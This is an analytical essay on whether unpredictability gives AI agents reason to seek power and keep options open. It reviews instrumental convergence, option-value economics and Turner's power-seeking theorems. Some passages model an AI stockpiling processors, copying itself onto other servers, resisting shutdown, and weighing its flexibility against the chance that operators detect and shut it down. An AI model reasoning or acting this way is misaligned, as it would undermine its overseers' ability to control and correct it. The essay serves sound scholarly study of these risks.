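# Unpredictability as a reason for AI to seek power and preserve options

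## The argument that unpredictability encourages power-seeking

In AI safety research, "power-seeking" means that an AI system gathers resources, influence or freedom of action because they help it do something else. The concern is about AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to reach goals in the outside world. For example, money, computers and staying switched on would all help an agent whose only goal is to prove theorems. If a very capable agent gained enough power, people could lose control over decisions that affect their lives, and some researchers think this loss could be permanent.

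Taking control from governments and companies would probably take years, and many people would react in ways nobody can predict. Some critics conclude that even a very intelligent machine would gain little from planning it. One reply is that an agent that cannot predict the future has more reason to collect resources and keep its options open, because these are useful in many possible futures. People who save money without knowing what they will need it for reason in the same way. The reply is plausible, but it combines several claims, only some of which concern unpredictability.

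### Why intelligence may help less over long horizons

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI that plans over years would gain much by doing so. They accept, for the sake of argument, that someone may build such an AI, and they do not dispute that AI will outdo people at engineering, hacking or marketing. They compare two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. Both firms have superhuman help with any task that yields a product someone can check on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design. The all-AI firm's only advantage is therefore whatever a machine adds in long-range strategy, which Barak and Edelman expect to be little.

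Barak and Edelman argue that forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they reach, until they level off at the accuracy of a simple rule of thumb. A better forecaster has an edge only up to that point. Weather is the standard example. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) put the limit at about ten days, after which large atmospheric simulations do worse than a guess from the local climate record. Barak and Edelman expect companies and countries to behave in much the same way, since they consist of many people who are hard to predict and who respond to one another.

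Barak and Edelman also cite evidence about people. On the Swedish army's entrance tests, men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, while future chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above it and future mayors about 0.6. The chief executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to running large organizations, leaders would come from the top tenth of a percent. This evidence is weak. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that the same numbers would appear if boards had to trade intelligence off against something else they want, such as charisma. It also amends the theory, suggesting that finding the best rules of thumb for a chaotic situation may take a great deal of skill, but that each further increase in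 intelligence brings less benefit.

Heninger (2023) calculated how quickly prediction can fail in a simplified game of pinball. Three round disks of radius R stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, with a gap of at least L between any two, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing among them. If two balls are launched along parallel lines a tiny distance d apart, they hit the curved surface of a disk at angles that differ by at least d/R. Each ball bounces off at the same angle at which it hit, so the angle between their paths is then at least twice that, 2d/R. By the time the balls reach the next disk, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart.

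With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, every bounce multiplies the error by 5 or more. After 12 bounces, an initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or roughly 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the middle of a disk would miss it. Quantum mechanics rules out a launch much more exact than this, and no amount of thinking can change that. Even well short of the quantum limit, a player who measures five times more precisely can predict only one more bounce.

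### Good plans without detailed forecasts

Heninger's result is about predicting the ball's path, which does not determine how well someone can play. By his own description, professional players catch the ball on the flippers, send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them, and avoid the disks. They don't need to predict the twelfth bounce because they never let the ball get that far. Heninger writes that someone who cannot predict "cannot plan a strategy that allows you to perform consistently well", but this is true only for a player who cannot keep the ball away from the disks.

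An agent can also make up for poor forecasts by adjusting its actions as events unfold. Nobody can forecast the weather a month ahead, but people can influence it a little by seeding clouds if, as AI Impacts notes, they adjust what they do every day as the errors build up. Heninger and Johnson concede that the statistics of a chaotic system often stay predictable when its exact path does not, though in some systems the statistics also drift. An insurer, for example, can decide how much cash to hold without knowing which house will burn. In a contest, an agent only needs to do better than its opponents, who are also guessing.

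An agent that can't predict the next ten years can still put itself in a position that will serve it in most of the ways they might go. This is a good answer to the claim that takeover requires a chain of exact predictions, but a weaker answer to Barak and Edelman, whose claim is comparative. People, firms and governments face the same uncertainty as the AI, have the same reason to build up reserves, and start out owning nearly everything. Unpredictability may therefore give an AI a motive to seek power, but it doesn't give it an advantage over humans. That advantage would have to come from somewhere else, most likely from hacking, engineering and research, where Barak and Edelman expect machines to excel. Their case then depends on humans having equally good tools for this work.

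### The argument in five premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The AI cannot foresee the long-run future in any detail.
2. This raises the value, to the AI, of assets that are useful in many possible futures.
3. Resources, influence and flexibility are such assets.
4. What the AI gains from getting them exceeds the cost and risk of getting them.
5. By getting them, the AI reduces human control.

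If all five premises hold, an AI's poor foresight gives it a reason to act in ways that reduce human control. The critics supply premise 1, and the pinball case is a very clear proof that there are some forecasts no intelligence can make.

Only premise 2 depends on unpredictability, and it is easy to overlook. An AI with perfect foresight would also want resources, since even a paperclip maker that could foresee the whole next century would need steel. To support premise 2, an argument must show that the AI would want more assets, or more adaptable ones, *because* it cannot see ahead. The usual argument is based on option value, the extra value of being able to choose later, after learning more. Suppose an AI will find out next year which of two regions has run short of electricity. It has good reason to keep a site in each and decide then. If it must commit to one region before it finds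 out, there is no option value, although a cash reserve might still help it cope with a shortage.

### Why many goals call for the same means

Premise 3 has the longest history. It rests on the difference between a final goal, which an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means to something else. It also rests on a standard picture of rational choice, in which the agent gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility. To evaluate a plan, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the probability that the plan leads to it, then adds the results. The sum is the plan's expected utility, and the agent picks the plan with the highest. If a chess robot gives a win the value 1 and everything else the value 0, a plan that wins seven times in ten has an expected utility of 0.7.

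Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that advanced AI systems of almost any design would share certain drives, or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example is a chess robot. It can't win any more games once someone unplugs it, so any plan that keeps it running scores better than one that does not. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds that the robot would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors, and that nothing in its utility function counts against stealing them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that space, time, free energy and matter would serve almost any goal.

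Most of this would hold in a perfectly predictable world, but one part depends on unpredictability. Omohundro also expects such a system to store copies of its data in several places, because damage tends to strike one place at a time. A robot that knew where the next fire would break out could keep a single copy somewhere else, so it scatters copies only because it does not know.

The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He calls a means convergent if it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different circumstances, and he concludes that many intelligent agents will probably pursue such means. His list includes self-preservation, stable goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He attaches conditions that later summaries tend to drop.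 Gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to expand or that has rivals of similar strength. An AI that is unsure whether such rivals exist faces strategic questions that Bostrom says nobody yet understands well. He also describes a case in which uncertainty is a reason to hold back. A world-ruling agent that doubts its own stability might choose not to develop technologies that would help a rebellion or make a collapse worse.

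Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that Bostrom's sentence moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the separate claim that agents will pursue it. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow similarly distinguishes what is useful to have from what it is rational to pursue. More money would help Thorstad with nearly everything he cares about, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe requires a still stronger claim, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

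Of the five premises, Thorstad's objection challenges premise 4 rather than premise 3. The downsides of getting power must include whatever the AI sacrifices by its own standards. Omohundro's robot sacrifices nothing by stealing because it cares only about chess, but an AI that puts real weight on honesty or human welfare would sacrifice a lot by committing the same theft. How much weight future systems will put on such things depends on how people train them, not on how unpredictable the world is.

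Premise 4 also has to account for risk. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes an agent that can stay where it is or gamble on reaching a more powerful position, with some probability p of ending up somewhere bad. If staying is worth 0.6, the stronger position 0.8 and the bad outcome 0, the gamble has the higher expected value only if 0.8 × (1 − p) is more than 0.6, so p must be below 25%. If staying is worth 0.75, p must be below about 6%. An AI that is already doing well has little to gain from a risky attempt to seize power, however useful the extra power would be.

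Premise 5 also needs its own defence. An AI that sells software and saves the proceeds gains resources, but its customers may not lose control over anything.

### What the AI may be unsure of

The claim that the future is unpredictable covers several kinds of ignorance. A common example in this literature is an AI whose final goal is to calculate digits of pi.

An AI may be unsure about the state of the world, such as whether a flood will reach its data centre or what electricity will cost in ten years. Spare capacity and a second site are sensible precautions, and they don't provoke anyone in particular.

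An AI may be unsure what other agents intend, such as whether its operators plan to shut it down or whether someone is building a rival. The AI's precautions can change those intentions, whereas stacking sandbags does not affect whether a flood comes. For example, operators who had not considered shutting the AI down may start to when they notice that it has been stockpiling processors.

An AI may be unsure of its own goals. If its task is to compute digits, for example, it may not know whether digits count if nobody ever reads them, or whether approximate digits count. It might keep its options open until it finds out, or it might instead defer to the people who gave it the task.

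An AI may also be unsure whether its actions will succeed. An attempt to copy itself onto another company's servers might fail, and people might notice. This kind of doubt is usually a reason to avoid bold moves, but Bostrom describes a case where it leads an agent to acquire more resources. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips can never be quite certain that it has made 32 good ones. Each check reduces its doubt without eliminating it, so the agent may keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as it has nothing better to do with them.

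All of this concerns the AI's own uncertainty, which is different from our uncertainty about the AI. People who do not know what an AI wants may still guess that it will want money, because money serves many ends. Tarsney models the two kinds of uncertainty separately. He represents chance events as forks in the agent's path, where each branch has a known probability. He represents an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, which the agent itself knows, as a utility function drawn at random. So a finding that most randomly drawn goals favour power helps an observer guess what an unfamiliar agent will do, but it does not support premise 2, which is about what the agent itself cannot foresee.

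### Three meanings of power

*Robustness and Resource Control*, by the philosophers Levinstein and Rushing (2023), gives the fullest treatment of the link between unpredictability and power. They think the debate has been using one word for three things.

Resource control, the kind of power people worry about with AI, is command over things that matter to humanity, including the ability to direct what other people do. Presidents and owners of national news companies have it. Controlling all the iron on earth would also count, but controlling one of Jupiter's moons would not, however much an agent might want it.

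An agent has goal-robust power when it can reach one fixed goal under many turns of events. If two people take the bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi in case the bus breaks down, she has more goal-robust power, even if the bus runs on time. In chess, a player near the end of a game can often work out the moves to checkmate. Nobody can do this in the opening, so good players take control of the centre, which tends to help whatever the opponent does later.

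A position gives an agent goal-agnostic power if an observer who does not know the agent's goal would judge it useful for many different goals. Survival ranks very high and money fairly high. The presidency ranks lower than one might expect, because it interferes with goals such as playing professional baseball or staying out of the news. Levinstein and Rushing remark that most people would accept an easy $10 million, while many would go out of their way to avoid becoming president.

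Someone who wants a sandwich and has the ingredients at home can simply make it. The more distant a goal is, the less an agent can plan the steps in advance, and the more it gains from being in a good position when surprises come. Levinstein and Rushing therefore conclude that a capable AI with a distant goal will generally seek goal-robust power, though they allow exceptions, such as when a fragile plan has a small chance of enormous success.

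Whether the AI would also seek to control resources depends, they argue, on what it wants and what it can already do. Someone who wants to become a monk has little use for money, and a car is of little use to someone who cannot drive. An agent that plans well works backward from its goal to determine what the goal requires, and acquires only that. A great mathematician would cross the street for $10 million, but she might not give up years of mathematics to get rich.

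Their main example is again an AI that calculates pi. The fastest method might be to turn all available matter into computers. But rival AIs, alien civilizations or cosmic accidents could wreck such a project, so the AI might do better to seed the galaxy with hardy microbes engineered to calculate pi. On Earth, it might see less point in seizing chip factories than in ensuring the survival of some economy that can keep making and improving chips.

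The example is less reassuring than Levinstein and Rushing seem to intend. To keep an economy healthy for centuries, an AI would probably have to steer the people who run it, which is resource control by their own definition. The threat of rivals makes a sprawling construction project fragile, but it also gives the AI a reason to acquire matter before a rival does. They grant that an AI might turn on humans if it saw them, or another AI that they might build, as a threat to its survival, or if it needed large amounts of a raw material that people also need. But an AI with no body of its own might want people around to trade with, and its dependence on electricity and the internet could make a takeover harder than the alternatives.

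They conclude that nobody should be very confident either way without knowing the AI's goal and the means available to it. Their personal estimate is a 25% chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence, but they give no calculation for it.

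## Option value: when uncertainty makes flexibility worth paying for

Premise 2 holds that an AI with poor foresight has more use for assets that serve it in many possible futures. Economists have studied a general form of this idea since the 1970s, mostly with forests, oil wells and factories in mind. They found that uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, but only if the agent learns something before it has to choose. They also found that uncertainty is a reason to delay acts that are hard to undo, and buying resources is often hard to undo.

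### Building on land that nobody can restore

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered a planner who can develop a piece of wild land now, or preserve it and decide again later. Development is irreversible, meaning that it is impossible or very expensive to undo. The planner does not yet know whether development will turn out well, but will find out before the second decision.

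*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) gives a simple version of this model, illustrated here with invented figures. Suppose development brings in $10 million in the first period. In the second, it brings either a gain of $60 million or a loss of $40 million with equal probability, for an average gain of $10 million. A planner who considers only averages expects $20 million from developing now and $10 million from waiting a period and then developing, so develops now. But a planner who waits can develop in the good case and leave the land alone in the bad one, so waiting is worth half of $60 million, or $30 million, which is more than developing now.

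The planner who used averages undervalued waiting by $20 million, and that difference is the option value of waiting. Arrow and Fisher named it quasi-option value because "option value" already had a meaning in environmental economics tied to people's dislike of risk. The planner in the example doesn't dislike risk and wants only the highest average return. According to *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997), many economists have since dropped the "quasi".

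In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible actions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists call this the irreversibility effect.

The effect does not rule out irreversible acts. If development brought in $25 million in the first period instead of $10 million, developing now would be worth $35 million, while waiting would still be worth $30 million. Arrow and Fisher wrote that "the effect of irreversibility is to reduce the benefits", and the planner then weighs the reduced benefits against the costs as usual. Fisher and Hanemann quote this line to correct another economist, who had confused option value with the overall advantage of waiting. In this example the option value is still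 $20 million, even though waiting is worth $5 million less than developing.

Fisher gives a short proof that option value is never negative. Let B(a, θ) be the benefit of act a if the future turns out to be θ, and let E stand for the average over all the futures. Then

option value = E[max B(a, θ)] − max E[B(a, θ)],

where "max" means picking the best act. In the first term the agent picks after it learns θ, and in the second it picks beforehand. The first term can't be smaller, because an agent that knows θ can always do whatever it would have done in ignorance. For the land, the first term is the average of 60 and 0, which is 30, and the second is the larger of 10 and 0, which is 10.

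The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists three conditions for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Fisher explains that postponing a decision helps only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Irreversibility matters because an agent that could undo any decision without loss would have no reason to hold back. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* makes this point about firms. If a firm could reverse an investment at no cost, it would only need to compare this year's revenue with this year's cost of capital, and uncertainty about later years would not affect when it invests.

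### How good the later information has to be

A position is flexible if an agent can easily move from it to many others. Cash is the usual example, since its owner can exchange it for almost anything. Jones and Ostroy (1984), in *Flexibility and Uncertainty*, relate the value of such positions to how much information the agent expects to receive later, and not just to what it doesn't know now.

Suppose that two futures are equally likely and that an agent can prepare for one of them. If it commits now, it gets 100 + s if it guessed right and 100 − s if it guessed wrong, where s stands for how much is at stake. On average it gets 100, whatever s is. Alternatively, it can pay a cost c to stay flexible, wait for a signal that is correct with probability q, and then choose. It now guesses right with probability q, so staying flexible is worth

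100 + s(2q − 1) − c.

Let s be 40 and c be 10. If the signal is always correct (q = 1), flexibility is worth 130. At q = 0.625 it is worth 100, the same as committing at once. At q = 0.5 the signal is no better than a coin toss, and flexibility is worth 90, because the agent gives up 10 for a choice it has no basis for making. The last column shows the values when the stakes are doubled.

| Probability that the signal is correct | Flexibility when s = 40 | Flexibility when s = 80 |
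|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 170 |
| 0.75 | 110 | 130 |
| 0.625 | 100 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90 |

The higher stakes add 40 to the value of flexibility if the signal is perfect and nothing if it is useless. The agent should pay for flexibility only if c is less than s(2q − 1), the value of the signal to an agent that is free to act on it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, similarly proves that option value in the land problem can never exceed the value of information in the whole decision. He adds that some of his conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land instead of only all or none of it.

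So "the future is unpredictable" may mean that the agent has more at stake in which future occurs (a high s), or that it will still be guessing when it has to choose (a q near 0.5). Higher stakes make flexibility more valuable, but poorer signals make it less valuable. Rasmusen draws a similar distinction for businesses. Uncertainty about whether a policy is good can help a firm, since the firm can abandon a bad policy, but random noise in its cash flow hurts because it makes it harder to tell when to do so. A more turbulent world may well both raise the stakes and make signals poorer. If s rises from 40 to 80 while q falls from 0.75 to 0.6, the value of flexibility to the agent falls from 20 to 16.

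Chaos, the critics' main example, doesn't necessarily make the later signal bad. Weather forecasts are useless a month ahead but good a day ahead. A shipping company that can change a route the day before departure can use the good forecast, and the option to wait is valuable because the earlier forecast is poor. Short-range forecasts don't help a company that must decide this year where to build a harbour. Whether they help an AI depends on how long its preparations take. If it can redirect money or computers within days, it can rely on short-range forecasts, which stay accurate despite chaos. If it needs ten years to build up an industry, it must choose the industry with almost no useful forecast.

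The traveller with taxi money, from Levinstein and Rushing's account of goal-robust power, is an easy case of this kind. She doesn't need to predict that the bus will break down, as long as she notices in time to call a taxi.

Ignorance can also make each piece of news more informative. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (working paper 1980, journal article 1983), Bernanke tried to explain why business investment comes in bursts. In one of his models, an investor's estimate of the chance of a good result is the share of white marbles in an urn. The investor adds a white marble after each good result and a black one after each bad result. An investor with one marble of each colour puts the chance at 50%, and one new result moves that to 67% or 33%. An investor with fifty of each also starts at 50%, but a new result moves the estimate by only about half a percentage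 point. Bernanke proves that the investor with fewer marbles should commit less to anything irreversible.

This is probably the best support for premise 2 from the economic theory, since the less an agent knows, the more it can expect to learn. But it depends on the true chance staying the same, as it does in Bernanke's model. In a world that keeps changing, last year's marbles may be little help in predicting next year's, and an agent could stay ignorant no matter how long it watched.

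### Why a wider spread makes an option worth more

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck apply the same reasoning to firms. They compare an opportunity to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The owner uses the option if the share price rises above the fixed price and lets it lapse otherwise. Fisher proves that Dixit and Pindyck's option value is formally the same as Arrow and Fisher's, so results about investing in factories also apply to decisions about preserving forests.

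The standard illustration is a firm that can build a factory to make one widget a year forever. The factory costs $1,000, and a widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. The interest rate is 10%, so a permanent income of $100 a year, starting next year, is worth $1,000 today. If the firm builds now, its expected profit is $100, since it expects $100 from the first widget and $1,000 from the rest, minus $1,000 for the factory.

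If the firm waits a year, it builds only if the price has risen. The factory is then worth $1,650, or $650 after subtracting the cost of building it. The chance of a rise is one in two, so waiting is worth about $295 today, discounted for the year's delay. Other pairs of prices would give a different value.

| Next year's price | Build now | Wait a year | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90 or $110 | $100 | $95 | −$5 |
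| $50 or $150 | $100 | $295 | $195 |
| $20 or $180 | $100 | $445 | $345 |
| $50 or $180 | $250 | $445 | $195 |
| $20 or $150 | −$50 | $295 | $345 |

The average price next year is $100 in each of the top three rows, and so the value of building now is the same. Waiting becomes more valuable as the two possible prices move apart, because a firm that waits gets the full benefit of a higher price and is not hurt by a lower one, when it can choose not to build. When the prices are close together, the firm does slightly better to build at once and collect the first year's income.

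People who can drop what fails can benefit from the upside of risk while limiting their losses. In *Pure Advantage of Risk*, Mandler (2017) argues that riskier new technologies raise expected output, contrary to the common view that risk is only a drawback we accept to get innovation. An AI with spare computing power that it could put into any of several projects would also gain from a wider spread in their possible results, as long as it could tell which projects were good before committing that power.

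### Why uncertainty also delays irreversible acts

Raising only the good price, from $150 to $180, adds the same amount to the value of building now and the value of waiting, so the advantage of waiting stays at $195. Lowering only the bad price, from $50 to $20, increases that advantage to $345. Waiting helps only by letting the firm avoid building a factory it would regret, since a firm that builds now also gets the high price if the price rises.

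Bernanke found that this pattern holds in general. His rule is that an investor should commit only if delay would cost more than the expected loss from a mistake, which is the probability that the next period's news will reveal the commitment as a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. Suppose delay costs $5, and there is a 20% chance of learning next month that the investment was a $40 mistake. The expected loss is $8, more than the $5 cost of delay, so the investor should wait. The rule applies whatever the investor's attitude to risk. Maoz calls this result the "Bad News Principle". Bernanke also points out that uncertainty doesn't affect the decision if nothing will reduce it soon, because there is then nothing to wait for.

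More uncertainty can therefore make the right to build a factory more valuable while also delaying construction. This complicates the argument about AI, because "gathering resources" can mean acquiring money, which is like the right to build, or acquiring a factory, which the agent must give up money to get.

Another of Bernanke's examples separates the two. A group of energy exporters has formed a cartel, and nobody knows how long it will last. Investors in an importing country can buy energy-intensive machines, which pay well if the cartel collapses and badly if it survives, or energy-saving machines, which pay a middling amount either way. They can also keep what Bernanke calls investible resources, which earn nothing but can be turned into either kind of machine. For a small firm these might be a line of credit, and for a country its labour, land and raw materials.

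In a simplified version, the cartel will either collapse within a year or last forever, with equal probability. Energy-using machines earn 10 a year without the cartel and 2 with it, energy-saving machines earn 5 either way, and each year's income counts for 90% as much as the previous year's. Buying energy-saving machines now is worth 50 in total, buying energy-using machines now is worth 56, and waiting a year to buy the right kind is worth 67.5. The investors therefore do best to leave their resources idle for the first year, even though idle resources earn nothing and either machine is certain to earn something every year.

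In Bernanke's full model, resources pile up during the pause, and investors put them all into energy-saving machines once the cartel's survival looks likely enough. Investment can pause even when opportunities are good. He calculates that if the three levels of profit rose a thousandfold, a hundredfold and tenfold, with the highest rising the most, investment would probably fall to zero, because picking the wrong machine would cost much more.

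For an AI, this reasoning supports collecting resources that are easy to repurpose, such as money, general-purpose computers and the goodwill of many customers. It counts against committing them too early to building a factory for one type of chip, or to any other act the AI can't reverse. An open bid for control would be an extreme case of such an act. Premise 2 is therefore true of only some resources.

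Whether an agent benefits from acquiring resources early also depends on the markets for them. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) find in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that the option to sell capacity later generally raises a firm's incentive to invest now, while the option to expand later lowers it. An AI that could resell its computers would lose little by buying them early. But if it could rent as many as it needed at any time, it would have little reason to stockpile them. Uncertainty gives an agent the strongest motive to hoard when it expects to need something it may be unable to buy later.

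There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares the theory with Canadian copper mines' decisions to add capacity, and finds that it explains both the size and the timing of their investments well. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* cites a fairly large body of research, mostly from finance and economics, in which managers put off investments when uncertainty is higher. But according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, this effect fails for decision-makers with a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, who are very reluctant to accept less at one time in return for more at another.

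### When uncertainty is a reason to act early

All these models assume that information arrives whether or not the agent acts. Fisher and Hanemann discuss the opposite case, in which the agent has to act to get the information. An oil company has to drill to find out whether there is enough oil off the California coast, and this strengthens the case for some drilling. How much drilling depends on how quickly the company learns. If a few exploratory wells can answer the question, the company has no reason to build the whole field to find out. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are less common, at least in environmental decisions. For example, a botanist can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone cutting the forest down.

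An AI's situation may be closer to the oil company's. It could study markets without trading in them, but it might have to own property to learn how people respond to a machine that does. That would favour small acquisitions that the AI could reverse if people responded badly.

Early action can also create later choices. A firm that enters a new market gives up the option to defer, but it may gain an option to grow there. *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* models the decision as a trade-off between these two options. Uncertainty raises the value of both, so uncertainty alone doesn't determine whether the firm should enter.

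The value of waiting also depends on whether the opportunity will still be there. Mason and Weeds (2003), in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?*, model firms that benefit from investing first. The threat that a rival will move sooner reduces the value of waiting and can eliminate it. If each firm's returns also depend on whether others invest, greater uncertainty can lead firms to invest sooner. In the widget example, a firm that expects a 70% chance of losing the site to a competitor if it waits would value waiting at 30% of $295, or about $89. Building now is worth $100, so the firm should build now. An AI with no serious rivals could follow Bernanke's rule and wait, but one that expected another AI to claim the same resources might have to act sooner.

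### When more options are worse

Option value is never negative before the cost of the options is subtracted, but it can be afterwards. The cost c in the signal example may also recur. If c is 10 a year and the stakes are 40, even a perfect signal that takes four years to arrive has no net value. A second data centre needs electricity, repairs and guards for as long as it stands idle, so an agent that doesn't know when its uncertainty will end can't predict the total cost of its flexibility.

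Choosing takes effort as well. Bernanke notes in a footnote that if decisions took no effort, there would never be any reason to rule a project out completely. But an agent with twenty possible projects has to keep checking all of them or accept that it will miss the moment when one becomes worthwhile. It may do better to drop seventeen and watch three closely. Economic models usually leave this effort out. For example, in Kreps's account of people who do not know their own future tastes, which Sadowski (2013) extends in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, a longer menu is never worse than a shorter one.

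People's reactions may matter most for an AI. In the case where the stakes are 80 and the signal is right three times in four, flexibility is worth 130 and committing is worth 100. Suppose the AI stays flexible by holding spare computers, and its operators may notice, grow suspicious and shut it down, leaving it with nothing. If the probability of this is 20%, flexibility is still worth more than committing, at 104. At 25% it is worth only 97.5, and the AI would do better to commit to a plan its operators can see and understand.

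Partners may react badly to an agent's flexibility even if they suspect nothing. A supplier will hesitate to build a production line for a customer that can leave at any time, and may offer better terms to one that has signed a ten-year contract. The customer can gain by giving up the option to leave, even if it is very uncertain about the next ten years.

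## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and whose uncertainty they use

In the option-value models, an agent knows what it wants but can't foresee what will happen. The best-known theorems about power-seeking AI instead assume an agent that knows exactly how its world works, and compare what it would do under many different goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved the central results, which show that keeping options open serves most goals, in a precise sense of "most". But the proofs don't depend on the agent being unable to see ahead, so they support premise 2 less than they may seem to.

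### A measure of power

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that makes one choice after another. At each step, the world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent picks an action. The probability of each possible next state, called a transition probability, depends only on the current state and the action.

A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as reward whenever it is in the state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much future rewards count. If γ is 0.5, a reward one step away counts half as much as the same reward now, and a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy earns the largest possible total discounted reward.

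Turner and colleagues treat each reward function as a possible goal, and define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their measure, which they write in capitals, is

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the state the agent starts from, and R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution. V\*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward the agent collects from s by following the best policy for R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent gets it whatever it does. E is the average over the distribution. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total into an average per step, which keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

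Suppose an agent can either shut itself down or go to a junction, from which it can reach any one of three end states, A, B and C. Shutdown and the end states are permanent, so an agent that enters one collects the same reward forever. Let the reward for each state be an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The POWER of shutdown is the average reward of a single state, which is 1/2. An agent at the junction can pick the end state with the highest reward, so the POWER of the junction is the average of the highest of three rewards, which is 3/4.

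### Why most goals favour the larger set of outcomes

If the agent is patient, with γ close to 1, almost all its reward comes from the state where it ends up. It will shut down only if shutdown has the highest reward of the four permanent states, which is true for a quarter of the reward functions. For the other three quarters, it will go on. If the agent is very impatient, with γ close to 0, it cares only about the next state, and each choice is optimal for half the reward functions.

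The general proof works by swapping values between states and doesn't need random numbers. Suppose shutdown is worth 10, A is worth 5, B is worth 2 and C is worth 0, so that a patient agent shuts down. If we swap the values of shutdown and A, the agent goes on instead. This swap turns every reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours going on, and never turns two different reward functions into the same one. So at least as many reward functions favour going on as favour shutdown. Swaps with B and C raise the count further. Of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four permanent states, only 6 give shutdown the 10.

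Turner and colleagues generalize this argument to any two actions where renaming some states would turn the set of outcomes available after the second action into part of the set available after the first. For any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements then favour the first action as favour the second. For a patient agent, only the long-run outcomes have to match in this way, but for the result to hold at every discount factor, whole paths have to match, which is a much harder condition to meet.

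*Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* (Turner, 2019) applies the idea to noughts and crosses, with goals that can favour any final board. In one position, five of the six possible moves end the game immediately, and the sixth leaves five more final boards within reach. For a patient agent, the sixth move is best for 50% of goals, and each of the others is best for 10%.

An action that leads to more POWER isn't always best for most goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' counterexamples, one road leads to three end states, and a second road leads more directly to two of those three. The first road has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the first road is a detour for any agent that wants an end state both roads reach, so it is best for only a third of goals.

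### Who is uncertain

"Most" in these theorems means most reward functions, so the count reflects an observer's uncertainty about the AI's goal. The AI knows its goal, the full state of the world and every transition probability. The junction example is deterministic, and going on is still the better choice for three quarters of goals. An agent that wants B goes to the junction because it is on the way to B, and doesn't need A or C to be available.

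Turner describes this as measuring POWER from behind a "veil of ignorance" about the reward function. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) illustrates the observer's position with chess. Someone who plays a far stronger program can't predict its next move but can predict that it will win, whether or not the program is uncertain about anything.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the rearranged rewards must stand for other agents that people might have built. If an agent is unsure which outcome is best, its expected utilities already account for that doubt, so it has no further reason to care what it would do if its rewards were rearranged. The theorems are therefore informative about real AI systems only if people could easily have built those other agents.

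The POWER formula can still represent an agent's own uncertainty if we treat the random numbers as the agent's beliefs. Suppose the agent has one fixed goal but doesn't know how well each of the four permanent states would serve it. If it will learn the true values at the junction, going on is worth 3/4 and shutting down is worth 1/2, so it should always go on. If it will learn nothing before it has to choose, all four states are worth 1/2 on average, and going on has no advantage.

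The calculation has the same form as the first term in Fisher's formula for option value, so it supports premise 2 only when the agent's uncertainty will resolve in time. It also assumes that the agent is as ignorant about shutdown as about everything else. An agent that was sure shutdown was worth 0.8 would shut down, even if it could learn everything at the junction.

The theorems allow random transitions, as long as the agent knows the odds. But Turner and colleagues point out that irregular randomness can make it hard for one set of outcomes to contain a relabelled copy of another, so the theorems may apply to fewer cases in an erratic world. The theorems don't show whether chance strengthens or weakens the preference for more choices. Tarsney and Gallow address that question directly.

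### Agents that do not know their world

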